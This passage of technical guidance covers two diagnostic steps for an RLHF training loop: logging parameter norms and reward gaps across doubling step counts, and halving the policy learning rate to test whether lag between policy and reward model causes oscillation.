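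3. **Log parameter norms and reward gaps.** Record the length of both parameter vectors and the average score gap on labelled pairs after, say, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 steps. If the gap is settling, each doubling of the run adds less than the one before, whereas on separable data each adds about the same amount. For a pair in which one response always wins, a constant step size eventually adds about 0.69 per doubling. A fixed set of prompts and responses is best for this, because otherwise the average gap may change simply because the policy writes different responses.

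4. **Halve the policy's learning rate.** Keep the reward model's learning rate the same and double the number of steps, or the slower policy will simply travel less far. Collect fresh labels at the same rate per step, which doubles their number. In the earlier length example at β = 0.1, a policy that moves 60% of the way to its optimum in each round keeps swinging between short and long answers, but one that moves 30% settles. In a full-scale run, compare the end points by the probabilities that the two policies give to a fixed set of responses, and repeat each run with several random seeds. If the end points differ by more than the seeds do, add a third run at a quarter of the original rate. When lag is the cause, the second halving should move the end point about half as far as the first. If the end point keeps jumping instead, the loop may have several equilibria, or none.
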